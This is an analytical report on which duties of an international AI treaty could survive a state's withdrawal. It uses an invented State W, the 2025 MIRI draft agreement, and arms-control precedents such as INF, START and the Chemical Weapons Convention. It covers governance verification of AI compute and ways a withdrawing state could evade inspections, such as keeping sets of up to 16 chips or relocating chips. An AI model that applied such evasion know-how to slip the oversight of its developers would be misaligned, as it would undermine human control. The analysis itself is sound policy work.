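# Which obligations of an international AI agreement could survive a state's withdrawal

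## What it means for a treaty duty to survive withdrawal

An international agreement on artificial intelligence would be a treaty in which governments promise to limit how they develop the most capable AI systems and to let others check that they do. Arms control treaties usually let a state withdraw, and an AI agreement probably would too. The state announces its withdrawal and remains a full party, with all its duties, until a notice period ends. Its treaty duties then end unless the treaty has a survival clause. This clause keeps certain named duties binding for a time, called the survival period, after the withdrawal takes effect.

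The case for such a clause is that a state can build up its AI capacity while it is a party, without cheating, and then leave. As long as it belongs, its rivals observe the limits too, and nobody has grounds to cut off its supply of chips. It can openly build data centres and train permitted models. If it then withdraws, it keeps the chips, data centres and models, and the remaining parties discover that they have held back while a competitor prepared.

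As of December 2026, no agreement limits frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

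The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024, but it does not cap the training of models. Villalobos and Maas found in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that most proposals for new international AI institutions lack a detailed analysis of treaty design. Withdrawal rules are part of that design, and negotiators will find them easier to settle before any state has a reason to leave.

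### What a leaving state takes with it

A current AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets those numbers. Computers run huge amounts of text and other data through the model, repeatedly measuring the error in its predictions and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. When training ends, the weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train, or can train it further.

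Training a frontier AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, connected in data centres with enough power and cooling to run them. Proposals to limit AI tend to work through hardware because a building full of chips is harder to hide than a copied file, and only a few companies can supply the chips. According to the *Summary* of a draft AI agreement from 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC makes them on machines that only ASML produces.

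Under an agreement of this type, a state would report its AI chips and open the sites that hold them to verifiers. Verifiers are the national or international inspectors and technical staff who check compliance. A declared data centre is a site that a state has reported and opened in this way. A covered model is one that a state trained while it was a party and subject to the agreement's limits. Training records show how a model was made, and include code, descriptions of the data and saved intermediate versions. Compute logs show which chips ran, when, and for what kind of work.

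State W, an invented country, has three declared data centres that together hold 100,000 high-end chips. It has trained one covered model, using 5 × 10²³ FLOP. It gives notice of withdrawal on 1 January 2030, and its withdrawal takes effect on 1 January 2031, after a twelve-month notice period.

W's model uses a modest amount of training compute, between the 10²² FLOP at which verifiers would start to monitor a training run under the 2025 draft and the 10²⁴ FLOP above which the draft would prohibit one. By MIRI's count, developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. W's stock of chips, however, would cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices, which MIRI puts at very roughly $500,000 for 16 chips of the Nvidia H100 class.

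If each of W's 100,000 chips can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the rated peak of an H100, and training achieves 40% of this, the chips would together deliver roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. W could then repeat the whole training of its covered model in about three and a half hours. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the draft's limit, would take just under three days, or about nine if W could not link its sites and had to use a third of the chips in one place. Real runs suffer breakdowns and need months of preparation, so these figures somewhat overstate W's speed, but W can do the preparation on paper before it leaves. A surviving duty that covered only the old model would therefore leave W free to train a much stronger one within weeks of its exit.

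### The default rule and the exception to it

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, concluded in 1969, sets out the general rules on leaving a treaty. Under Article 70, a state no longer has to perform the treaty once its withdrawal takes effect, but the rights, duties and legal situations already created by performing it remain.

The protection for existing rights would give the remaining parties only limited help. If W handed over compute logs in 2029, they would have a good argument for keeping the logs, because W delivered them in performance of the treaty. But years of past inspections would not give them a right to inspect in 2031. An inspection in 2031 is future performance, and so is obeying a limit on the use of the covered model, so by default both duties end when W withdraws.

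Article 70 applies unless "the treaty otherwise provides or the parties otherwise agree", which allows states to include a survival clause. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), on which states based the Convention, confirmed that such provisions prevail over the default and gave two examples. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state that leaves still has to answer for what it did as a member. Under a 1962 Brussels convention on nuclear-powered ships, liability for a nuclear accident continues for a certain period after the convention ends, for any ship licensed while it was in force.

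The human rights rule concerns conduct that is already over. The rule on ships is closer to what an AI agreement would need, because the duty follows an object that came into use under the treaty and is still dangerous afterwards. A surviving duty on covered models could take roughly the same form. But the ship rule imposes liability, which requires payment only if there is an accident. A duty on models would require W to admit inspectors, or refrain from something it wants to do, year after year, when it has already decided that the agreement no longer suits it.

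Several other rules in the Vienna Convention bear on W's position:

- A state may withdraw only as the treaty provides, or with the consent of all the parties. If the treaty has no exit provision, a state can leave only where the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and it must then give at least twelve months' notice.
- Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a state leaves the whole treaty or none of it. W could not drop the training limits and keep its right to inspect others.
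- A state may take back its notice at any time before it takes effect. W could change its mind on 31 December 2030.
- Withdrawal does not touch duties that a state has independently under other international law. If W had also promised inspections in a separate treaty, it would still owe them.

### Long notice, long inspections and survival

Two other arrangements are easy to mistake for a survival clause because they also keep inspectors at work for a long time. The difference shows in the duties W would have on 1 July 2032 if it gave notice on 1 January 2030 under each of the three.

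| Rule in the agreement | W's status on 1 July 2032 | What W owes on that day |
|---|---|---|
| Three years' notice | Full party until 1 January 2033 | Every duty |
| Ten years of inspections for parties, twelve months' notice | Former party since 1 January 2031 | Nothing |
| Three-year survival clause for inspections, twelve months' notice | Former party since 1 January 2031 | Inspections only, until 1 January 2034 |

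A long notice period is legally the simplest of these, since W remains an ordinary party and no one has to work out what a former party owes. But it holds W to the training limits as well as the inspections, and a government that believes its security is at stake is unlikely to wait three years before acting. Many governments would refuse to sign on those terms.

Arms control treaties commonly set a fixed inspection period, which may run for years after the parties have destroyed the weapons. The duty to accept these inspections does not survive withdrawal, because it binds only parties. If W withdraws, the inspections stop on the same day as its other treaty duties, even if years remain in the period.

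Under a survival clause, a state that withdraws loses its vote and its other rights under the agreement but still owes the duty that the clause names. States have accepted such a clause in the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects existing foreign investments in energy for 20 years after a state's withdrawal takes effect.

### The choices in a survival clause

Drafters first have to decide which duties survive. Keeping all of them would amount to a longer notice period. The main candidates in an AI agreement are inspection of declared data centres, limits on covered models, and the keeping of training records, and they differ greatly in what they would demand of the withdrawing state. Storing records is cheap and reveals little, but admitting foreign inspectors to a data centre that may by then be doing military work is a great deal to ask of a state that has just withdrawn.

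The clause must also specify what the duty attaches to. If it attaches to W's three buildings, W can move the chips to a fourth in 2031, and inspectors will have access only to the empty ones. If it attaches to the chips wherever they go, verifiers need a reliable way to identify and follow 100,000 of them. If it extends to every data centre W builds in future, W is bound almost as if it had never withdrawn. Models raise a similar difficulty because W can copy the weights, train them further, or use the old model's outputs to train a new one. The clause has to define which of these results still count as the covered model. An inventory drawn up on the day W gives notice is also harder to evade than one drawn up a year later, after W has had time to move chips or alter models.

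How long a duty survives withdrawal depends on when the survival period starts. A three-year period normally runs from the date withdrawal takes effect, so for W it would end on 1 January 2034. If it ran from the date of notice, it would end a year earlier, and W would owe the duty anyway for the first of the three years because it would still be a party. Drafters could also start the period for each model on the date W finished training it, so that the duty ends first for the oldest models.

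The length of the period should depend on how quickly the thing it covers loses importance. Algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability, weakens any duty tied to an old model, because after a few years W or anyone else can match that model with a much smaller training run. Chips also lose importance as newer ones outperform them. There is no reason to expect the same number of years to suit every duty.

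Someone also has to do the checking. While W was a party, it presumably had a say in how the verifiers worked, and some of them may have been its own nationals. After W leaves, the same body answers only to the remaining parties, some of which are W's rivals. W might prefer inspectors from a neutral state, or sensors that verifiers installed before it left. Any of these arrangements needs rules on access, confidentiality and settling disputes. If the clause preserves the inspections but not these rules, W will still have a duty, but there will be no agreed way to carry it out or enforce it.

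Finally, the clause should set out what the remaining parties owe W in return. They might promise to keep secret what inspectors see, to keep selling W spare parts for its declared sites, or not to impose sanctions on it merely for leaving. Without such promises, W's main reasons to comply would be its reputation and the fear of reprisals. The clause should also say what happens if the remaining parties break their promises. Under the Vienna Convention, a serious breach by one party can entitle another to suspend the treaty between them, but W could not be sure that this rule protects a former party. The Convention lets states write their own rules on breach, so the clause could release W from inspections if, for example, the remaining parties leaked what inspectors had seen.

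If W looks for another way out, it will most likely argue that circumstances have changed fundamentally since it signed. The Convention allows that argument only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Fast progress in AI would be a weak ground, since the negotiators would already have been worried about it.

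## What existing proposals for an AI agreement say about exit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the draft that set the training limits for State W, also has detailed rules on leaving. Its authors work at MIRI and want governments to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under the draft, a state would have twelve months to give up its large stocks of AI chips before it left. Afterwards, inspectors would have no right to enter, but the remaining parties could use force if the state tried to build superintelligence.

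Scher and colleagues (2026) left the treaty articles out of the paper when they published it in conference proceedings in July 2026, and referred readers to the longer version. The November 2025 text is therefore still the one to examine.

### The limits a state would be leaving

The agreement would begin with the United States and China, and other states would join later. These two make up an Executive Council, which decides by consensus. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body tracks chips, coordinates verification and updates the technical limits. The main limits are:

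- No party may carry out or allow a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- A party must report any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before it starts, and US and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing.
- No party may put more than 10²³ FLOP into post-training, which is further training of an existing model.
- Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a declared data centre.

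Scher and colleagues set the ban's threshold slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in mid-2025, to leave a margin for algorithmic progress. The limit on chips is meant to make the limits on training enforceable. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, so the owner of a small unmonitored cluster could not practically carry out a banned run.

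State W's 100,000 chips are 6,250 times the threshold for a cluster, and all three of its data centres fall under the agreement. Its covered model, at 5 × 10²³ FLOP, needed approval, so W had to show inspectors its training code and data, but the inspectors could not remove any data from the site. The Technical Body could ask for copies of the model, including the final version. When W leaves, the remaining parties will have its declarations and any copies the Technical Body asked for. Much of the other evidence of how W trained the model may exist only on W's premises.

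### Twelve months to disarm

Article XV of the draft gives the agreement unlimited duration. A state may withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the agreement's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording also used in nuclear treaties such as the INF Treaty. It must give the Technical Body twelve months' notice, which is long for arms control, since the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days.

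During those twelve months, the state must help verifiers certify that it will be unable to build or run dangerous AI systems after it leaves. It must move all its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment to a place abroad that the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. For W, this means shipping abroad or destroying about $3 billion of chips during 2030. The article has no intermediate deadlines, so W could delay for most of the year before anyone could show that it was in breach.

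Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these steps go beyond the withdrawal provisions they found in earlier treaties, but included them to make it less likely that the remaining parties would have to use force. Under the last paragraph of Article XV, a state that has left is still subject to Protective Actions. These are measures to stop a state or any other actor from developing superintelligence, and they include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, a party must first try other means, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must keep its action proportionate, publicly explain its purpose and targets, and stop once the threat has gone.

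This paragraph comes closest to a survival clause, but it places no duty on W. It only records that the remaining parties think they may act against W. They promise one another not to retaliate against a justified Protective Action, and that promise would no longer bind W. Scher and colleagues base the right to take such action on self-defence under the UN Charter, but W would certainly dispute that the Charter allows a pre-emptive strike on a data centre.

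All of W's other obligations end on 1 January 2031. It no longer has to update its register of chips every 90 days or admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours. It may hide its facilities from satellites, which the agreement had prohibited, and delete its training records. It keeps the weights of its covered model, which is below the banned level, and may train that model further without limit.

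These freedoms matter even if W has given up its clusters, because Article XV requires it to remove only groups of chips above the threshold. W may keep any number of separate sets of up to 16 chips, which it can connect after it leaves. One hundred such sets, or 1,600 chips, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about one with 1,000. A surviving right to inspect would help most with clusters of about this size, which are big enough to matter and may be too small to find from outside.

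### If State W keeps its chips

Suppose instead that W gives notice on 1 January 2030 and then refuses to hand anything over. It is still a party for the rest of the year, so its refusal is a breach. Any other party can complain, and W then has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can call for sanctions, recommend Protective Actions or require W to give up hardware.

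The Council can do this only by consensus. The United States and China might agree quickly if W is a smaller power, but if W is one of the two, it can block the finding. An earlier version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, has an almost identical withdrawal article. Its Council, however, has 15 members and decides most matters by majority, so no single state could stop it from acting. Scher and colleagues later chose a two-member Council because no agreement would work without both countries, and because a small body can change the rules faster.

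A party may also take Protective Actions on its own, subject to later review by the Council, but only if it has credible evidence that W is carrying out, or is about to carry out, activities aimed at superintelligence. The draft presumes that aim when someone breaks the training limits without authorisation, but keeping chips is a separate offence. If W shuts out inspectors and says its data centres are running hospital software, the remaining parties can prove that it has failed to disarm, but they have only weak evidence of the conduct that would justify force.

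W's legal position improves once it has left. It remains responsible for its breach in 2030, but under the default rule it may no longer have to hand over the chips. A short survival clause could settle this by requiring a state that has not finished disarming when it exits to finish afterward.

Such a clause would probably not get the chips out of W, since a government that kept them in violation of the treaty while still a member is unlikely to surrender them after leaving. W is more likely to comply with a surviving duty to accept inspections, because it could keep its chips and would only have to let verifiers confirm how they were being used. Inspections would also give W some protection, since evidence that it was not building superintelligence would weaken the case for attacking it. If W later expelled the inspectors, the remaining parties could respond to that definite, public act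 instead of having to guess W's intentions from satellite images.

Under inspection, though, W would still have the chips. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for H100s, W could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in just under three hours. At the slower speed assumed earlier for W's chips, the run would take about seven hours, and verifiers might still not be able to raise the alarm until it was over. Inspection is therefore a weaker safeguard than removal if W would comply with either. But W may well refuse removal, so inspection is worth having as a fallback.

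### Would a great power accept these terms?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that withdrawal is hard to deter. They point to North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite UN sanctions. They also list stronger barriers that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either country permanently shut down the other's chips. Manufacturers could build new chips with locks that disable them unless several countries keep approving their use. Or states could put their most important AI data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner withdrew.

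Unlike a survival clause, these barriers would work without the leaving state's cooperation. But governments would have to accept some foreign control over their own infrastructure from the start, and some of the technology is not ready. Scher and colleagues expect on-chip controls that could withstand a competent state to take two to five years to develop.

Even the milder terms in the draft have drawn doubt. In an online discussion, one critic asked why a superpower would give power to a body if it could never take that power back, and noted that after the Second World War the Soviet Union rejected a plan for the United States to give up its nuclear weapons to a UN body. One of the drafters replied that the team had no particular expertise in withdrawal terms and little confidence in the ones it had chosen. The drafter still thought few states would want to leave if world leaders feared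 superintelligence, because members would get chips to run existing models, while outsiders would get none or would risk having their AI projects disrupted.

This reply is persuasive for a country that imports its chips, but much less so for the United States, whose companies design most of them, or for China, which is building its own supply. It also depends on leaders still being afraid, and a government is most likely to withdraw after it has changed its mind about the danger or come to fear a rival more.

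The terms might also discourage a state from giving honest notice. Under Article XV, announcing withdrawal triggers the duty to disarm, so W would do better to stay in the agreement and cheat, or to leave without warning, than to follow the procedure and lose its chips. A survival clause that let W keep its chips under inspection would make lawful withdrawal more attractive, but it would also make leaving easier, which is a drawback if the aim is to keep W in. Another participant in the discussion wanted leaving to be harder, and reported that similar agreements had often broken down in several war games they had taken part in.

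### Shorter notice and a fixed term

The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights is much easier to leave. A party can denounce it at any time without giving a reason, and its exit takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period ends. No duty continues after that. The other parties lose little when a state leaves, because the convention mainly requires each government to manage the effects of AI through its own laws and oversight bodies. Parties must document risks and report on what they have done, but they do not have to admit foreign inspectors to data centres or limit the size of training runs. These exit terms are therefore poor evidence of what states would accept in an agreement that required both.

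Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a cap on training compute like the one in the 2025 draft, but is more concerned that a state may need to withdraw quickly. He assumes that China and all NATO members have signed, that some other states have not, and that no signatory can switch off another's chips. Under these assumptions, states would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

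Finke recommends letting a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, that has bought enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could leave the signatories bound while that country caught up. Finke notes that four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements. He would not include a withdrawal clause at all if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

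Under these terms W would be out on 1 May 2030 with all its chips. The remaining parties would have little chance to prepare in four months, which is about the time Scher and colleagues allow new members just to locate their chips and bring them together in declared sites. A survival clause would be especially useful here, because W needs to be free to train larger models to answer a rival, but not to be free from inspection. If the training limits ended after four months and inspections continued for another year, W could respond to the outsider while the remaining parties watched how far it went. W would probably object that the inspectors would learn how it was responding and might tell its rivals.

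None of the exit terms that Finke describes in his survey of earlier treaties works this way. The closest is in the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. If a state is in an armed conflict when its twelve months' notice runs out, it remains bound until the conflict ends. This postpones the exit itself, so all of the state's obligations continue. An AI agreement could similarly keep W as a party until verifiers certified that its clusters were gone. W would then gain nothing legally by stalling, but a state that did not want to disarm could still declare that it had left.

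Finke also wants the whole agreement to end after five years unless the parties agree on how to continue. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for safely raising the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it lapse. Finke recognises that AI developers who expect the agreement to lapse could spend its final years preparing to expand.

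W could do the same without withdrawing. A survival clause written only for withdrawal would not apply if the agreement expired and every party's duties ended together. To keep inspection or record duties in force after a fixed term, drafters would have to make the clause cover expiry too. Every former party would then owe the same duties to all the others, which governments may find easier to accept than duties that bind only the state that left.

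## Ten years of inspections after the missiles were gone: the INF and START treaties

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty gave inspectors access to former missile bases for ten years after the missiles were gone. The 2025 draft AI agreement shares its withdrawal wording. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in December 1987, and it took effect on 1 June 1988. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had three years to destroy these missiles and finished in May 1991, after eliminating 1,846 Soviet and 846 American ones. The main inspection rights lasted 13 years, until 31 May 2001.

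### How Article XI worked

Article XI of the treaty, which the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reproduces in full, allowed several kinds of inspection. Between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect, each side could visit the bases and support sites the other had listed, to check its count of missiles and launchers. Inspectors then watched the other side destroy the missiles. When a base closed, they had 60 days to confirm that nothing banned was left there.

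These inspections ended soon after the missiles were destroyed, but two other rights lasted the full 13 years. Each side could make a set number of short-notice visits each year to listed sites, including bases that had already closed, and could monitor the gates of one of the other's missile plants around the clock.

The quota fell in two steps:

| Period | Short-notice visits a year for each side | Total for each side |
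|---|---|---|
| June 1988 to May 1991, during destruction | 20 | 60 |
| June 1991 to May 1996 | 15 | 75 |
| June 1996 to May 2001 | 10 | 50 |

Each side could therefore make up to 125 visits in the ten years after elimination. The Soviet side had declared 133 sites and the United States 31, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), so the Americans could visit each Soviet site about once in the decade, while Soviet inspectors could visit each American site about four times. In the last five years, if the Americans had picked sites at random, a former Soviet base would have had less than a one in ten chance of a visit in any given year. The visits were spot checks that depended on the host not knowing where the inspectors would go.

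Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* describes how an inspection worked. The inspecting side announced its arrival in the country at least 16 hours ahead, but named the site only after its team had landed. Within an hour of that notice, the host had to stop any banned equipment from leaving the site, and it had nine hours to get the team there. Up to ten inspectors then had 24 hours to look into every building, vehicle and container large enough to hold a banned item. If they wanted a photograph, the host's escorts took it. Their report could contain only facts, and the two governments decided whether those facts amounted to a violation.

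Up to 30 inspectors from each side lived outside the gates of a factory in the other country, but they could not go inside. The Americans watched the Votkinsk factory in Russia, which had stopped assembling the banned SS-20 missile but still assembled the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile. The second stages of the two missiles differed in length by only a few centimetres, so the American team X-rayed and measured large loads as they came out, and could look inside a missile container eight times a year. Soviet inspectors did similar work at a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II.

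Inspectors could make short-notice visits only to sites on the agreed list, so neither side could use its quota to search a suspicious building elsewhere. Richter calls these visits "anytime, anywhere" inspections, which overstates their reach. The quota also excluded missile factories. After the second year, gate monitoring would end in both countries if 12 consecutive months passed without either assembling a missile whose stages resembled the banned ones. The Magna plant no longer made the Pershing II, so Soviet inspectors could stay in Utah only because Votkinsk was still assembling such missiles.

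### What the inspectors did and found

Published counts of the inspections differ. The State Department's fact sheet gives 851 by the United States and 540 by the Soviet Union and its successors, and Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded* (2001) adds these up to 1,391. A few days after the fact sheet came out, the US envoy Steven Steiner counted 540 by the United States and 311 by the other parties, a total of 851, in a Moscow speech printed in International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). The fact sheet probably gave the combined total as the American share, in which case 1,391 counts the American inspections twice.

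An earlier table, in the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994), supports Steiner. It shows that the United States had carried out 459 inspections by June 1994, not counting its work at the Votkinsk gates. The 80 quota visits remaining would bring the total to 539. In Interfax's *RF, US Military Observers Hold Last Rotation Under INF Treaty* (2001), a Russian general gave another count, 770 American and 440 Russian inspections. His count may differ because the Russian military included other activities.

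By June 1994 each side had made 105 short-notice visits, the most that the treaty allowed in six years. The Americans seem to have continued to make all the visits they were allowed. If Steiner's figure and the 1994 table are both right, Russia and the other successor states made only about 36 of the 80 visits they had left. They may have been saving money or seen little point in returning to the same 31 American sites.

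After May 1991, inspectors only had to confirm that the former bases were still closed and that nobody had resumed banned work there. At most sites this was routine. German officials recorded 74 inspections at the country's 12 former missile sites between 1989 and 1998, most of them before June 1991, and 11 of the sites later went to civilian use. The Americans were more interested in former SS-20 bases that now housed the SS-25. Inspectors there could tell the two missiles apart with radiation detectors because an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one. Richter reports that the short-notice visits ran without major problems throughout.

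Most of the disputes were at Votkinsk. According to The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile*, the two sides quarrelled in March 1990 over the American X-ray system there. Richter, who dates the same events a year earlier, writes that the Soviet side refused to let the Americans scan three railcars carrying missile stages. The US secretary of state complained to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts settled the matter in five days of meetings at the plant.

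Another dispute arose on 25 December 1993, when a training model of a new long-range missile left Votkinsk. *From the Archive* (*Journal of Policy & Strategy*, 2026) recounts that Russia would not let the Americans use all their inspection procedures on it. An empty missile canister also left the plant improperly. The United States concluded that Russia had broken several of the treaty's rules. *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control Agreements* (Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 1997) reports that Russia expressed regret, blamed a misunderstanding at the plant for the canister and promised to prevent a repetition.

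The disputes concerned particular railcars or canisters that inspectors had watched leave the plant, and the two governments could discuss them from shared facts. None of this proves that inspections kept either side in compliance, since perhaps neither wanted to rebuild these missiles in the 1990s.

### A ban without inspections

The ban had no end date, so it continued after the inspection period ended in May 2001, but the two sides now had to check compliance with satellites and other intelligence. They could still call a meeting of the treaty's joint commission, and 11 years later they were still exchanging the required notifications, according to a US statement published on the Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces blog (2012). The commission could not settle every dispute, however. The Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed* reports that, before inspections ended,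 Russia had complained to the commission for about a year that an American target missile called Hera violated the treaty, while the United States insisted that it did not.

The dispute that ended the treaty concerned the 9M729, a new Russian cruise missile. According to an opinion article setting out the American case in The Moscow Times (2019), the United States first complained in 2013, American officials raised the matter more than 30 times, experts from the two sides met six times, and Russia denied until 2017 that the missile existed. The State Department formally accused Russia of a violation in every annual report from 2014 to 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Russia replied that it had never designed or tested the missile for a banned range. An analysis for the Carnegie Endowment (2018)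 judged a deliberate violation unlikely, so specialists outside government also disagreed about what had happened. Richter notes that the two governments no longer had any jointly gathered data to check such accusations.

Inspection rights that lasted longer might not have resolved this dispute. Quota inspections covered only listed sites and excluded factories, and the gate monitoring was for ballistic missiles, so a cruise missile from another plant could have escaped both. Inspectors who found a 9M729 could have measured only its exterior, but the dispute was about its range. An inspection right that covers only the sites and weapons known when the treaty was signed becomes less useful as the inspected state develops new ones.

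Article XV let either party withdraw on six months' notice and contained no survival clause. The United States gave notice on 2 February 2019 and suspended its own obligations the same day. Russia suspended its compliance in March, as Meduza's *Russia has abandoned its intermediate-range missile moratorium* recounts, so neither country was observing the treaty for most of the notice period. The treaty ended on 2 August. On 18 August the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned.

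Afterwards Russia promised not to deploy missiles of this class if the United States did the same. *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium* (Liang, 2025) reports that NATO rejected the offer almost at once because it believed Russia had already deployed some. In October 2020 President Putin proposed mutual inspections of certain sites, including American missile defence bases in Europe and Russian bases in Kaliningrad. The two governments exchanged more proposals in the winter of 2021 to 2022, but no inspections followed, and Russia dropped its promise in 2025. Two former parties were therefore willing to discuss access after the treaty had ended, but they had to negotiate it from the beginning, at a time when neither trusted the other.

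### START I and the gap of 2009 to 2011

The American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk for eight years after INF inspections ended in 2001, because START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, gave them a separate right to monitor the plant. Russia had the same right in the United States but had not used it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections*, so the Russian team left Utah.

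START I took effect on 5 December 1994 for a term of 15 years. The parties had seven years to make their reductions, and AFP's *US-Russian START I Treaty Cuts Warheads To Under 6,000 Each* (2001) reported that they met the final ceilings on the last permitted day. Inspections continued for another eight years. Unlike the INF Treaty, START I let each side keep thousands of warheads, so most inspections checked weapons still in service. Each side could also visit sites that the other had declared and since closed, to confirm that the other was not using them for anything the treaty prohibited.

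Inspections under START I stopped when the treaty expired on 5 December 2009. Presidents Obama and Medvedev had hoped to have a successor treaty ready, but their negotiators needed four more months to finish it. The two governments promised in a statement to continue in the spirit of the old treaty, but this gave inspectors no right of entry. New START took effect on 5 February 2011 and inspections began that April, after a break of 16 months.

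During the break, the United States could no longer watch new missiles leave Votkinsk. Neither side could open the front section of a missile to count its warheads or check that a closed base was still closed, and neither had to hand over flight data from missile tests. Both could still use satellites to count silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads inside a missile. The two countries got through this period without a crisis, but they had good reason to behave because both wanted the new treaty. A state that has withdrawn because it rejects an agreement would not have that reason.

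Inspectors never regained some of the access they had lost. New START did not restore the permanent team at Votkinsk, and it only required Russia to give notice before new missiles left the plant.

### New START without inspectors

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and allowed it 18 inspections a year, some of which it could use on formerly declared sites. Both countries carried out all 18 in 2011, according to the US government's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. The two sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, and in February 2023 it suspended the treaty but said it would still respect the numerical limits. In response, the United States withheld some of its own data. When New START expired on 5 February 2026, neither country had inspected the other for almost six years.

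Russia and the United States both remained parties throughout, yet Russia shut out the inspectors and the United States had no way to make it readmit them. Enforcing inspections under a survival clause would be harder still, because the state refusing access would already have left the agreement.

Russia had also offered to keep New START's limits after the treaty ended. The United States was not interested and wanted a better agreement that included China, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an account of the first six months without the treaty in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. In February, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. But by August, Kommersant reported, there was no dialogue at all.

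In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November the Russian-led military alliance CSTO regretted that the limits had lapsed, according to the state outlet Sputnik (*CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START*, 2026). Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen the same month on the need to reduce nuclear risks, Sputnik also reported (Blinova, 2026, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). Agreeing on that aim does not give inspectors access to missile bases.

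In both treaties, Russia was more willing to promise a limit than to admit inspectors. It offered to stop deploying INF missiles but proposed inspections only a year later, and it said it would observe the New START limits while keeping inspectors out. This counts against the idea that a state leaving an AI agreement might give up the training limits but continue to accept inspections. The Russian cases are an imperfect guide, because Russia was at war for much of this time and said that inspections would expose its forces. But a state leaving an AI agreement might well object that inspections would expose its data centres.

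### Chemical plants converted to civilian use

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, addresses a problem closer to the one data centres pose, because a chemical plant can make either weapons or ordinary products. In principle a state had to destroy its weapons plants, but it could ask the other members for permission to convert one to civilian use. If they agreed, it had to destroy all specialised equipment and remove any features that distinguished the buildings from an ordinary factory. The converted plant was not allowed to handle the chemicals that the Convention restricts most tightly.

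Part V of the Convention's Verification Annex, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, also requires the state to let inspectors into the converted plant at any time for ten years after the head of the inspection body certifies that the conversion is complete. Inspectors may observe every area, activity and piece of equipment, and take samples to test for banned chemicals. The state must report each year on what the plant is doing.

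Once inspectors confirm that the state has destroyed everything on a plant's agreed inventory, they must end their regular checks and promptly remove their instruments. The Convention therefore reserves its ten years of access for plants that still exist and might be turned back to making weapons. The INF Treaty applied its inspection period to every former base, whether or not anything useful was left there. The Convention's approach is the better model for an AI agreement, since a data centre that stops training large models can start again without rebuilding.

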